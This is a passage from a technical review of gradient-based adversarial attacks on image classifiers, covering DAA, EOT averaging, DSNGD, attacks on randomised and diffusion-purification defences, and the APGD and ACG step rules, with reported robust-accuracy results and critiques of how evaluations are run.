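DAA's only random choices are the optional random starts and the repeated shuffling of images into batches. Between shuffles, the update is deterministic. The interaction between images needs no gradient evaluations beyond those PGD makes on the same images, but it does require comparing every pair of images in a batch.

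Zheng and colleagues tested DAA on adversarially trained networks, using those of Mądry and colleagues for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy with the cross-entropy loss. Within each row, all attacks use the same number of runs and steps.

| Dataset and radius | Runs × steps | PGD | PGD with momentum | DAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 50 × 200 | 89.49% | 89.29% | 88.79% |
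| Fashion-MNIST, 0.2 | 10 × 100 | 68.54% | 69.72% | 65.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1 × 100 | 45.09% | 45.86% | 44.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 1 × 100 | 14.59% | 17.73% | 14.43% |

DAA has a clear advantage over PGD on the two datasets of small greyscale images. A single run of DAA lowered accuracy to about 90.5% on MNIST, compared with 92.5% for PGD, and to 67.6% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 71.5%. With restarts, DAA's lead fell from 2.0 to 0.7 points on MNIST and from 3.9 to 2.8 on Fashion-MNIST, so restarting PGD recovered part of the gain from the interaction. On CIFAR-10, DAA's lead was 0.11 points at the usual radius.

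Zheng and colleagues set h so that two images at the median distance have a kernel value of 1/M. With their MNIST settings, c = 1.1 and M = 200, 200 images at that distance would together have only about 0.5% of the weight of the image's own gradient. An interaction this small can change a sign only where the image's own gradient is very small compared with the other terms. This could happen on every pixel of an image that the model classifies very confidently, because the cross-entropy is then flat. But DAA's lead on MNIST was just as large with the margin loss, which doesn't flatten in this way (88.85%, compared with 89.57% for PGD). The interaction may therefore matter most on individual pixels with little influence, such as those in the black background of a digit. Zheng and colleagues did observe that DAA's perturbations were concentrated around the digits, while PGD's were scattered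 over the image.

They suggest that DAA gained so little on CIFAR-10 because the photographs are too complex and varied for a batch to represent their distribution well. Images that are far apart barely interact, and the attack then reduces to PGD. They also report that 50 steps of DAA lowered an ImageNet network's accuracy to 16.43% at ε = 2/255, while a random start followed by one gradient step left it at about 70%. They give no PGD result for the same network, so this comparison mainly reflects the difference between 50 steps and one.

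## When does averaging gradients over random samples help?

An attack can compute several gradients under different random conditions and take an ordinary sign step along their average, whereas Langevin attacks add noise to the perturbation itself. Averaging requires more gradient evaluations per step, so it is worthwhile only if a single gradient is unreliable, either because the loss surface is rough or because the defended model is randomised.

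### One average for two problems

The attack replaces PGD's gradient with the mean of N sampled gradients:

ĝ = (g₁ + … + g_N) / N

What the mean estimates depends on what the attacker varies. With noise on the input, each sample is gᵢ = ∇L(x + δ + ξᵢ), where ξᵢ is a fresh draw of noise. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so as N grows the mean approaches

E[∇L(x + δ + ξ)] = ∇E[L(x + δ + ξ)]

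The gradient averaged over random points near an input is the gradient of a smoothed loss, whose value at each point is the average of the original loss around that point. This holds only if the original loss has no jumps.

If the model is random, the attacker can average gradients over repeated runs on the same input. A defence might, for example, rotate each image by a random angle before classifying it. Each sample is gᵢ = ∇L_r(x + δ), where r is a fresh draw of the model's random choices, and the mean approaches the gradient of the loss averaged over those choices. This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT), and Athalye and colleagues used it against defences that transform their inputs at random.

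### How many samples a sign step needs

Suppose one coordinate of the sampled gradients has standard deviation s. The sum of N independent samples has variance Ns², so their average has variance s²/N and standard deviation s/√N. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples. *DIGN* (2026) gives the same result for the whole gradient: if V is the expected squared distance of one sample from the true mean gradient, the average of N samples has an expected squared error of V/N. The number of samples needed depends on how large V is relative to the squared length of the mean gradient.

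PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so an error in a component matters only if it changes the sign. If the noise is Gaussian, the average of N independent samples has the wrong sign with probability Φ(−√N·|μ|/s), where μ is the component's mean, s is the standard deviation of a single sample, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

| Samples per step | Wrong sign, noise twice the mean | Wrong sign, noise ten times the mean |
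|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 46% |
| 5 | 13% | 41% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 33% |
| 100 | below 0.001% | 16% |
| 1,000 | practically never | 0.08% |

When the noise is ten times the mean gradient, a single sampled gradient has the correct sign only slightly more often than chance, and a third of the signs are still wrong after averaging 20 samples.

Taking many short steps also averages out this noise, even with one gradient per step. Consider a pixel whose true gradient always points the same way, with noise ten times the mean. With one gradient per step and steps of ε/4, the pixel in the long run lies on average only 26% of the way from its clean value to the correct edge of its interval. Averaging 20 gradients per step raises this to 77%, while using a single gradient with steps of ε/40 raises it to 86%. The shorter steps need several hundred gradient evaluations, about as many as 20 steps with 20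 samples each. If a comparison adds samples without also trying more and shorter steps, EOT can therefore appear to provide a gain that plain PGD could have achieved with the same computation.

Extra samples stop helping sooner against some defences than others. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* found that averaging gradients with EOT was no stronger than ordinary PGD on its randomised model. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019), whose defence sends each input along a randomly chosen path through the network, found no significant gain beyond ten samples.

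### Smoothing a rough loss

A one-dimensional loss shows what input noise can do. Let

L(δ) = δ + 0.1 sin(100δ)

Averaging gradients over random samples helps when the loss has small ripples and the noise is wide enough to average them out. Consider a loss that rises steadily overall but has ripples, so that its slope at perturbation δ is 1 + 10 cos(100δ). The slope is negative at 47% of points, so PGD's sign step often goes the wrong way. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the height of the ripples by exp(−(100σ)²/2). At σ = 0.01, 61% of the height remains and the smoothed slope is still often negative. At σ = 0.03, only 1% remains and the smoothed slope is positive everywhere.

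Estimating the smoothed slope also takes many samples. At σ = 0.03, the sampled slopes have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 7. A single sample has the wrong sign 47% of the time, the average of 20 samples about 26%, and the average of 200 about 2%.

Smoothing is much less useful for escaping a poor local maximum in an image. In the two-peak example, uniform noise wide enough to move the single pixel by more than 2 either way would remove the lower peak. But for a CIFAR-10 image, the Euclidean distance from the clean image to a corner of the ball is about 55ε. Independent noise drawn from [−ε, ε] for every pixel value shifts the image along the line between them by only about 0.6ε, or 1% of that distance. The noise averages over narrow bumps but is too small to span a wide valley, so a smoothed attack still needs restarts.

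### DSNGD: one noisy gradient per step

In a trial on MNIST, Schwinn and colleagues replaced PGD's gradient with an average over noisy copies of the image. The success rate kept rising until about 500 samples per step, which would make a 100-step attack cost 50,000 gradient evaluations. Their 2020 method, dynamically sampled nonlocal gradient descent (DSNGD), avoids most of this cost by reusing old gradients. Each step goes as follows:

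1. Add uniform noise of width σ to the current image, clip it to the pixel range, and compute one gradient there. Store the gradient and the noisy image.
2. Give each stored gradient a weight. The weight is 1 if its noisy image lies within σ of the current image in the maximum norm, and exp(−10 × distance) if it lies farther away.
3. Add up the weighted gradients, take a sign step along the sum, and project.
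4. Adjust σ for this image using the gradient of the loss with respect to σ, keeping it between 0 and ε.

After 100 steps, the sum contains 100 gradients, although each step computed only one. The older gradients come from other points and may no longer describe the loss at the current one, so Schwinn and colleagues reduce their weights. They found that the attack was weak without this weighting. With a history of 1,000 gradients, successive directions were about as similar as with 100 new samples at every step.

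The weights depend heavily on the radius of the ball. On the 0–1 pixel scale, two images in the CIFAR-10 ball are at most 0.063 apart, so the most distant gradient has a weight of 53% before noise. This makes DSNGD on CIFAR-10 close to an unweighted sum of all the gradients in its history. In the MNIST ball, with ε = 0.3, the smallest weight is 0.2%.

Schwinn and colleagues gave every gradient attack 2,000 evaluations per image on the same 1,000 test images. For PGD they tried runs of 20 to 400 steps with 5 to 100 restarts, and for DSNGD they used five runs of 400 steps. The table gives robust accuracy, averaged over five networks where they trained the networks themselves.

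| Network | PGD | PGD with Nesterov momentum | PGD with DSNGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 48.4% | 49.6% | 47.0% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 59.3% | 59.2% | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| CIFAR-10, fast-FGSM training | 43.4% | 44.0% | 37.0% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR-10, restricted hidden features | 27.1% | 32.4% | 0.0% | 42.1% |
| MNIST, PGD training | 92.4% | 93.6% | 90.1% | 95.0% |
| MNIST, fast-FGSM training | 88.8% | 88.6% | 85.0% | 92.8% |

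DSNGD gained 1.3 to 2.3 points over PGD on networks trained with PGD or TRADES, and far more on the defence with restricted hidden features, whose gradients mislead PGD. Fast-FGSM training, which uses one-step perturbations from random starts, produced CIFAR-10 networks of very uneven quality, with a standard deviation of 13 points in their accuracy under DSNGD. On one of them, DSNGD's success rate was 21.4 points higher than PGD's. If that network is one of the five averaged, it alone accounts for 4.3 points of the 6.4-point average gain.

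The gain shrinks on smooth surfaces because nearby gradients are then alike. If the loss is linear or quadratic around the current image, symmetric noise leaves the average gradient exactly equal to the gradient at the centre, and sampling adds nothing but error. Schwinn and colleagues saw this in the learned noise widths. On a fast-FGSM network with a flat, spiky loss, σ stayed relatively high. On a PGD-trained network with a smooth loss it fell towards zero, and DSNGD's advantage there was 0.2 points. (As printed, their update for σ subtracts the gradient of the loss, which would favour widths that lower the loss the attack is trying to raise.)

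Nesterov momentum, which is similar to averaging past gradients without noise, made PGD weaker on most of the networks, including the one with restricted hidden features. This suggests that the noise in DSNGD mattered and that averaging alone would not have been enough, although momentum weights old gradients differently. Schwinn and colleagues don't report a run of DSNGD with σ fixed at zero, which would have settled the question.

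### SPSA as a check without gradients

The last column of the table comes from simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which estimates gradients from loss values alone. It draws a vector v whose coordinates are all +1 or −1 at random, and one sample of the gradient is

[L(x + cv) − L(x − cv)] · v / (2c)

for a small constant c. The difference in the loss depends on all the coordinates at once, so the others act as noise on any particular one. If all 3,072 gradient coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image have the same size, that noise is 55 times the signal. Schwinn and colleagues averaged 8,192 samples at each of 100 steps, and even then an estimated sign would be wrong about 5% of the time.

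Researchers use SPSA, which does not use gradients, to detect gradient masking, because it should not beat an attack that does use them. The defence with restricted hidden features passed this check, since SPSA left 42.1% accuracy with 400 times the computation, compared with 27.1% for PGD. But DSNGD and an attack that follows the decision boundary both reduced the defence's accuracy to 0.0%, so a gradient-free attack doing worse than PGD does not rule out masking.

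### k-winners-take-all: a loss full of jumps

The k-winners-take-all defence is designed to mask gradients. In every layer it keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which activations it keeps, so the loss jumps.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the version that keeps 10% of activations. When they ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original evaluation's 40, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the margin along a random direction. Even for changes below 0.1% of the pixel range, it stayed roughly constant for a short distance, jumped, and stayed constant again, so a gradient describes only the flat stretch where the attacker computes it.

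Averaging gradients doesn't fully solve this problem, because the equality between the average gradient and the gradient of the smoothed loss breaks down at jumps. Consider a staircase that is flat except for a rise of 0.01 at every multiple of 0.01. Its gradient is zero wherever it exists, so the average of any number of gradients is zero too, although the smoothed loss climbs with a slope of about 1. An attacker can recover that slope from loss values. With Gaussian noise ξ of standard deviation σ, the average of

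[L(x + δ + ξ) − L(x + δ − ξ)] · ξ / (2σ²)

is the gradient of the smoothed loss, jumps included.

Tramèr and colleagues say their attack uses such finite differences, computed from 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255 at each of 100 steps. The formula in their appendix instead averages backpropagated gradients, which would miss the contribution of the jumps. At ε = 8/255, the attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with this defence from 50.0% to 0.16%, and that of a network with the defence but no adversarial training from 13.1% to 0%. The defence therefore made adversarial training less effective than it is on its own.

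In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) averaged 16 backpropagated gradients at noisy copies of the image, which takes less computation. With 100 steps, this lowered the accuracy of a k-winners-take-all network from 48.2% to 30.7%. Even ten such steps, or 160 gradients, lowered it to 33.1%, much better than 100 ordinary steps. Gradients on neighbouring plateaus therefore carry some information about the overall slope. Tramèr and colleagues used 1,250 times as many samples per step on a different trained network, so the gap between 30.7% and their 0.16% could come from the number of samples, from the jumps between plateaus, or from both.

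### Smoothing and EOT together

Eustratiadis and colleagues also attacked four defences that add random noise to a network's weights or activations. These networks have both rough loss surfaces and random outputs, so either kind of averaging might help. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy after ten steps.

| Defence | Neither | Input noise, 16 samples | EOT, 16 samples | Both, 16 × 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
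| Parametric noise injection | 50.6% | 48.7% | 49.1% | 34.8% |
| Learn2Perturb | 58.9% | 55.0% | 54.4% | 47.2% |
| SE-SNN | 46.6% | 39.7% | 39.5% | 21.3% |
| Weight-covariance alignment | 72.0% | 61.1% | 58.4% | 53.3% |

Eustratiadis and colleagues conclude that the two averages serve different purposes and work best together. However, their combined attack uses 256 gradients per step, while the attacks that use only one of the averages use 16. The researchers also tested up to 32 samples of one kind alone. This was weaker than the combination, but even 32 samples require only an eighth of the computation.

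The nested design is also wasteful because its 16 × 16 grid reuses each noisy image 16 times. If the attacker instead drew new input noise and new model noise for every gradient, the average of 256 gradients would estimate the same expected gradient with no more variance than the grid. Even 16 such draws would sample both sources of randomness. The two middle columns may be so similar because the input-noise attack already averages over the model's random choices, if each forward pass draws fresh model noise.

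The combined attack looks less impressive beside longer runs of PGD. With 100 steps and no input noise, PGD left accuracy at 31.4%, 20.5%, 13.9% and 58.6% on the four defences, in the order of the table. It was stronger than the combined ten-step attack on all but the last, using at most 1,600 gradients per image compared with 2,560. Adding input noise to the 100-step attack lowered accuracy by another 17.7 and 21.0 points on the first and last defences, but by only 2.3 and 1.4 on Learn2Perturb and SE-SNN. On those two, taking more steps achieved most of what smoothing seemed to contribute in ten steps.

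### What counts as correct when predictions vary

A randomised model may classify the same perturbed image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Suppose it is right on 60% of runs. If the evaluator runs the model once per image, this image adds 0.6 to the expected number of correct answers. If the model takes a majority vote over many runs, the image almost always counts as correct. If a single error in many runs is enough to count as a failure, the image almost always counts as wrong. Evaluators can report any of these three measures as robust accuracy.

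*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) averages the class probabilities over several random draws, predicts the class with the highest average, and reports the mean accuracy over ten independent evaluations. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) defines the defended model as the average over infinitely many draws and approximates that average with 50 draws.

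The number of random draws used to classify each image can raise or lower measured accuracy. Du and colleagues tested one defence on the same saved perturbations with one draw and with 50. With 50 draws, accuracy fell from 43.53% to 41.76% under the maximum norm but rose from 70.00% to 77.65% under the Euclidean norm. More draws turn a likely answer into a near-certain one, so accuracy rises if most borderline images are classified correctly more often than not, and falls otherwise.

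More draws also make the measured accuracy more stable. In three repeated attacks on the same 60 images, accuracy was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33% with one draw, and 55.00%, 56.67% and 58.33% with 50. The results for a few images remain uncertain even with 50 draws. If the model is right on 55% of draws, a vote over 50 draws is wrong about a quarter of the time, and a vote over 150 is wrong about 11% of the time. For this reason, *Stochastic Security* (2020) used 15 draws to compute each attack gradient but 150 to confirm that the attack had succeeded on an image.

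Unless the attacked images are retested on fresh random draws, an attack can look stronger than it is because of lucky draws. DiffAttack reported reducing one randomised defence's accuracy to 46.88%. When Du and colleagues ran its pipeline and tested the resulting images on 50 fresh draws, accuracy was 61.57%.

### Reducing variance against random transformations

Sitawarin and colleagues studied defences that apply a random series of image transformations before classification. They used 33 kinds of transformation, including blurring, added noise, colour changes, compression, cropping and swirling. For each prediction, the defence randomly selects which kinds to use, their order, whether to apply each one and how strongly. They tuned the defence to be as robust as possible and then attacked it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

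| Attack | Imagenette, ε = 16/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.04% | 81.12% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.46% | 61.13% |
| Usual EOT attack | 70.79% | 33.83% |
| Their attack | 6.34% | 29.91% |

Sitawarin and colleagues summarise the Imagenette result as a reduction of 83%, against 19% for the usual attack, where both figures are percentage points. On CIFAR-10 the advantage was only 3.9 points.

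They attribute this to variance in the gradients. For a smooth, convex problem, a gradient method with noise of size s in its gradients has an error of order 1/T + s/√T after T steps, so noise slows it down. Their attack keeps several running averages of past gradient signs, each with a different memory, and moves along their mean. It also changes the loss and borrows from transfer attacks a change to backpropagation that favours the gradient through skip connections.

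The change of loss matters because the usual EOT attack averages the cross-entropy losses of the draws, which gives more weight to draws it has already fooled. With two classes, the gradient of one draw's loss is proportional to 1 − p, where p is that draw's probability for the true class. Suppose p is 0.9 under one draw and 0.001 under another. The attack then gives the second draw about ten times the weight of the first, even though the second is already misclassified. If the attack instead computed the loss of the average probability, the weights would be proportional to p(1 − p), and the first draw would get about 90 times the weight of the second. Sitawarin and colleagues average the logits and use a loss that is linear in them, which weights all draws equally.

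The new attack differs from the baseline in its loss, backpropagation and momentum, so the 64-point gap on Imagenette does not measure variance reduction alone. The gap does show that a standard EOT attack can miss nearly all of a defence's weakness. Even with the new attack, accuracy took more than 1,000 steps to level off.

AutoAttack did worse than the simple baseline on both datasets. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute this partly to AutoAttack stopping at the first error, which suits a deterministic model. Against a random model, the attacker should keep raising the expected loss until the model misclassifies the image on most random draws. Counting AutoAttack as successful on every image it caused the model to misclassify even once lowered accuracy on Imagenette only to 77.34%.

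### Diffusion purification

Most recent work on attacking randomised defences concerns diffusion purification. This defence adds random noise to the input image, uses a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise step by step) to produce a clean image, and classifies the result. DiffPure, the best-known version, originally reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, set the protocol that later evaluations follow, which runs PGD for 200 steps on CIFAR-10 with 20 EOT samples per step. Attacking one image therefore takes 4,000 gradient evaluations, each through the whole purification process. The same number of samples appears in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), *Divide and Conquer* (2025), *NADD* (2026), *TARO* (2026) and *AMRM-Pure*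 (2026), but it is a convention and gives little indication of how many samples these defences require.

The accuracy of each sampled gradient has mattered more than the number of samples. Storing every intermediate image for backpropagation takes too much memory, so the DiffPure evaluation used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient by solving another equation numerically. With adjoint gradients, Lee and Kim's PGD attack left DiffPure with 74.38% robust accuracy. Backpropagating directly through a shortened version of the purification lowered this to 46.84%. *ADBM* (2024) computed the full gradient and got 45.83%.

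Du and colleagues also computed full gradients, recomputing the intermediate images when needed, which roughly doubles the running time but keeps memory constant. With 20 samples per step and one draw at test time, this attack reduced accuracy to 43.53%. Another attack also averaged 20 samples but computed gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged, and it left accuracy at 80.39%. Averaging more samples reduces the random error in a gradient, but not error that is the same in every sample.

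This also undermines tests of whether N is large enough. *Stochastic Security* found that its attack, which used approximate gradients, was close to full strength at 15 to 20 samples, where the defence kept 54.9% accuracy. Du and colleagues also used 20 samples, but with full gradients, and lowered accuracy to 6.08% on a slightly modified version of the defence. The earlier attack had levelled off because its gradient approximation limited it. The same doubt applies to TARO's 88.56% under the maximum norm, since its evaluation used only 20 steps and a one-step approximation to the gradient through the purifier.

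Noise in the final accuracy measurement can also mislead. *Keep It Real* (2025) reran the PGD and EOT attack on a diffusion defence at ε = 8/255 and found that accuracy kept fluctuating between iterations. It averaged 28.1% over iterations 50 to 100, with a minimum of 21.9%, so reporting only the minimum would overstate the attack's typical strength by about six percentage points.

### What averaging cannot recover

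In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) argue that EOT leaves much of the masking in place. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a diffusion defence kept 71.9% accuracy under PGD and 59.3% with EOT, but only 23.7% when they fixed the defence's random draws and let the attack use the same ones. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used a similar attack and also concluded that these defences rely on randomness to evade effective attack directions.

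Yuezhang and Wei call the 23.7% the genuine robustness and attribute the rest to poor gradients. Whether they are right depends on what the attacker is allowed to know. Athalye and colleagues define white-box access to exclude the outcome of the random choices, so under their definition the attack with fixed draws does not apply to a defence that draws fresh, secret noise for every image. DIGN states the difference in terms of the gradient g. To first order, the best single perturbation raises the expected loss by ε‖E g‖₁, while one that could adapt to each draw would raise it by ε E‖g‖₁, which is at least as large.

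Yuezhang and Wei's measurements can be used to estimate how much better averaging could help. Perturbations computed for two different sets of random draws had an average correlation of 0.0818. If ρ is the average correlation between the best perturbations for two independent draws, each scaled to length 1, then the mean of these perturbations over all draws has length √ρ, and no single perturbation can have an average correlation with them above √ρ. Here √0.0818 is 0.29. Their EOT perturbations reached 0.17, so more samples or a better optimiser might strengthen the attack, but no perturbation that has to work for all draws could come near a correlation of 1. The difference between 59.3% and 23.7% is therefore due partly to a weakness of the attack and partly to protection that lasts as long as the draws stay secret.

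Some newer defences try to increase this protection by training the model so that its gradients differ more between draws. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, place small trainable filters in front of an ImageNet classifier and penalise them when their gradients align. This raises the variance of the sampled gradients relative to their mean, so an attacker needs more samples to estimate the average gradient as accurately. But DRIFT uses only four filters, and if the choice of filter is its only source of randomness, an attacker can compute the exact average of all four gradients at each step instead of sampling.

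## Can a better direction or step rule do the job without randomness?

Most of the random attacks described so far were compared with PGD using a fixed step size, the ordinary gradient as its direction and, often, the cross-entropy as its loss. An attacker can improve each of these with a deterministic rule that needs little extra computation. If such a rule finds the same adversarial examples, the randomness was only making up for PGD's poor settings.

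### APGD: a step size that adjusts itself

Croce and Hein designed APGD so that the user chooses only the number of steps, N. The step size η starts at 2ε, the full width of the allowed interval, and can only shrink. Each step goes as follows:

1. Take an ordinary sign step from the current perturbation δ and project it, which gives a point z.
2. Move to δ + 0.75(z − δ) + 0.25(δ − δ′), where δ′ is the previous perturbation, and project again.
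3. If the loss is the highest so far, record the new point as the best.
4. At a checkpoint, decide whether to halve η.

The attack halves η if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack did not halve η at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

Each time the attack halves its step size, it continues from the best point it has found. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the N steps, and each later interval is shorter than the one before by 3% of N, down to a minimum of 6%. With N = 100, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The step size can therefore shrink to ε/64 for the last few steps.

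In the cycle example, PGD with a step of 2 alternates between 0 and 2. Halving the step to 1 takes the run from either point to the peak at 1. The condition on the best loss catches longer cycles. A run that climbs for four steps and falls back on the fifth raises the loss 80% of the time, so it would always pass the 75% test, but its best loss stops improving.

The second line of the algorithm adds momentum by carrying a quarter of the last move into the next. Away from the edges of the ball, a pixel that keeps moving in the same direction settles into steps of the full length η. If its gradient changes sign at every step, its step length s settles where s = 0.75η − 0.25s, which gives s = 0.6η. The momentum therefore shrinks a zigzag by 40% but doesn't eliminate it, so the attack still needs to halve η.

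### What the step rule gained

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 defended networks. The versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 or 2ε, with or without momentum, and every attack had five runs of 100 steps. APGD gave lower robust accuracy than the best of the six on 32 networks with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with the DLR loss. The comparison favours PGD, because its best setting for each network was chosen after seeing the results.

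APGD's average gains were modest over PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4, which was most often the strongest of the six. APGD lowered average robust accuracy by a further 0.8 points with cross-entropy, 1.0 with the margin loss and 1.9 with DLR. Switching the same PGD from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered average robust accuracy by 4.4 points.

The table separates the effects of momentum and the adaptive step. It gives robust accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and five runs of 100 steps.

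| Network | Step ε/4 | Step ε/4, momentum | Step 2ε | Step 2ε, momentum | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 44.83% | 44.81% | 46.46% | 44.99% | 44.56% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 55.24% | 55.21% | 56.24% | 55.30% | 55.08% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 90.88% | 90.29% | 91.97% | 91.03% | 89.40% |
| MNIST, one-step adversarial training | 87.40% | 86.30% | 90.19% | 87.23% | 84.74% |
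| ImageNet, adversarial training | 31.4% | 31.4% | 34.0% | 31.9% | 30.9% |

At a step of ε/4, momentum made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and gained about a point or less on MNIST. At 2ε, where zigzags are widest, it gained between 0.9 and 3.0 points, so its benefit came mostly from compensating for a step that was too long. Adapting the step gained a further 0.1 to 1.6 points over momentum at ε/4.

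APGD also makes better use of long runs. On four networks, Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes, and the loss levelled off below APGD's every time. When they gave APGD a larger step budget N, its loss rose more slowly at first, because it kept taking large steps for longer, but ended higher.

APGD, which sets its step length by a deterministic schedule, lowered accuracy further than WITCHcraft, which draws a random step length for every pixel. On the networks that Mądry and colleagues released, a single 100-step run of APGD left accuracy at 44.75% on CIFAR-10 and 90.57% on MNIST, while WITCHcraft left 45.20% and 91.68% with the same number of steps. Even with 500 steps, and so five times the computation, WITCHcraft left 91.00% on MNIST. The figures come from different papers, and APGD's radius on CIFAR-10 was about 1% larger, but the lead on MNIST is too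 large for such differences to explain.

Better random starts performed well. ODI, which spreads out its starting points in the logits, reached 44.45% on the CIFAR-10 network with 400 gradient evaluations, while five APGD runs reached 44.56% with 500.

APGD did worse than PGD mainly on defences that mask gradients, where PGD's crudest setting, a fixed step of 2ε, was often best. On a network trained with a method called feature scattering, PGD with cross-entropy left 66.79% accuracy at a step of ε/4 and 57.31% at 2ε, while APGD left 62.03%. A step of 2ε moves every pixel to one end of its interval, and Croce and Hein describe the result as an "informed random search". Erratic movement seems to help when the gradient is misleading. But AutoAttack, the ensemble that includes APGD, lowered the same network's accuracy to 36.64%, so the 2ε run had found less than a third of the adversarial examples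 that the ε/4 run missed.

### A direction that remembers the last one

APGD changes PGD's step size but still takes its direction from the current gradient. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (Yamamura, Sato and colleagues, 2022) changes the direction, using the conjugate gradient method. This is a classical method for functions shaped like a long, narrow ridge, where gradient steps zigzag and make little progress along the top. It adds a multiple of the previous direction to the gradient, chosen so that, on a quadratic function, moving in the new direction doesn't change the slope along the previous one. With exact step lengths, it reaches the maximum of a concave quadratic in n dimensions in at most n steps.

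Their attack, Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), starts with the direction s₀ = g₀, the first gradient. At every later step k it computes

y = gₖ₋₁ − gₖ

β = −⟨gₖ, y⟩ / ⟨sₖ₋₁, y⟩

sₖ = gₖ + β · sₖ₋₁

δ ← Π[δ + η · sign(sₖ)]

Here ⟨a, b⟩ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and Π is the projection. If the denominator is zero, ACG sets β to 0. It takes η from APGD's halving rule and leaves out the momentum term. Substituting β into the third line gives ⟨sₖ, y⟩ = 0, so the new direction is at right angles to the latest change in the gradient. The classical guarantee doesn't carry over to ACG, because the sign step replaces every coordinate of sₖ with +1 or −1, which generally breaks the right angle, and because the halving rule doesn't find exact step lengths.

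Take an example with two pixels, ε = 8 and η = 4 on the 0–255 scale. The first step has moved δ from (1, −6) to (5, −2), and the gradient has changed from (3, 1) to (−1, 2). Then

y = (3, 1) − (−1, 2) = (4, −1)

β = −(−1 × 4 + 2 × −1) / (3 × 4 + 1 × −1) = 6/11 ≈ 0.55

s = (−1, 2) + 0.55 × (3, 1) ≈ (0.64, 2.55)

PGD follows the signs of the new gradient and moves to (1, 2), which returns the first pixel to its old value. Both coordinates of s are positive, so ACG moves to (9, 2) and projects to (8, 2). ACG therefore keeps increasing the first pixel, even though the gradient for that pixel has changed sign.

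When β is negative, ACG subtracts a multiple of the old direction. If the new gradient in the example were (2, 0.5), β would be −0.64 and s would be (0.07, −0.14). The second pixel would then move down, although both gradients point up. ACG can therefore move a pixel against its gradient by a fixed rule, whereas DALE does this at random, through the noise inside its sign step, and WITCHcraft never does it.

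### How much ACG gained

Yamamura and colleagues tested ACG and APGD on 64 robust networks from RobustBench: 42 for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 and five for ImageNet. Both attacks used the margin loss and ran for 100 steps. The reported attack success rate is a share of all test images, including those the network misclassified before the attack, so it equals 100% minus robust accuracy.

With five restarts, ACG had a higher success rate than APGD on 63 of the 64 networks. The gain was between 0.1 and 1.2 points on 62 of those networks and 6.1 points on the other, and the median over all 64 was about 0.4. A single run of ACG matched or beat five runs of APGD on about three quarters of the networks. With the DLR loss, ACG had the higher success rate on all 64, often by more than a point.

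The extra arithmetic hardly affects the running time. On the network with the 6.1-point gain, five runs took 21 minutes 16 seconds with ACG and 22 minutes 6 seconds with APGD. One run of ACG took just under 7 minutes and fooled the network on 53.40% of images, while the five APGD runs fooled it on 49.67%.

ACG's first run starts at the centre of the allowed set, so it involves no random choice. Yamamura and colleagues also tested ACG with one run of 500 steps instead of five restarts. The two versions differed by less than half a point on every network, and the long run still beat five restarts of APGD on 63 of the 64. Random starts therefore gave ACG almost no advantage over a longer deterministic run. The comparison didn't include a single 500-step run of APGD, so it doesn't show how much of the long run's advantage over APGD came from its length.

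They chose the formula for β by trying seven from the optimisation literature on three CIFAR-10 networks and keeping the best, but those three networks are also among the 64. ACG's largest gain, 6.1 points, was on one of the three. Success rates on that network ranged from 44.87% to 55.77% depending on the formula, and three of the seven formulas did worse than APGD. ACG's wins on 60 of the other 61 networks are better evidence for it than its largest gain, because those networks weren't used to choose the formula.

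### Why the new direction works

The clearest evidence is how often the wrong class with the highest logit, which the attack pushes the input towards, changes during a run. On CIFAR-10, it changed at least once for 42.47% of inputs under ACG and 1.36% under APGD. The average number of changes was 2.14 for ACG and 0.02 for APGD.

These changes matter on images where only one attack succeeds. On average, ACG fooled the network on 0.68% of images where APGD had failed, and the reverse happened on 0.06%. In 96.14% of ACG's extra successes, the two attacks finished on different wrong classes, compared with about 6% when both succeeded or both failed. Nearly all of ACG's advantage therefore came from reaching a different class rather than increasing the loss further towards the same one.

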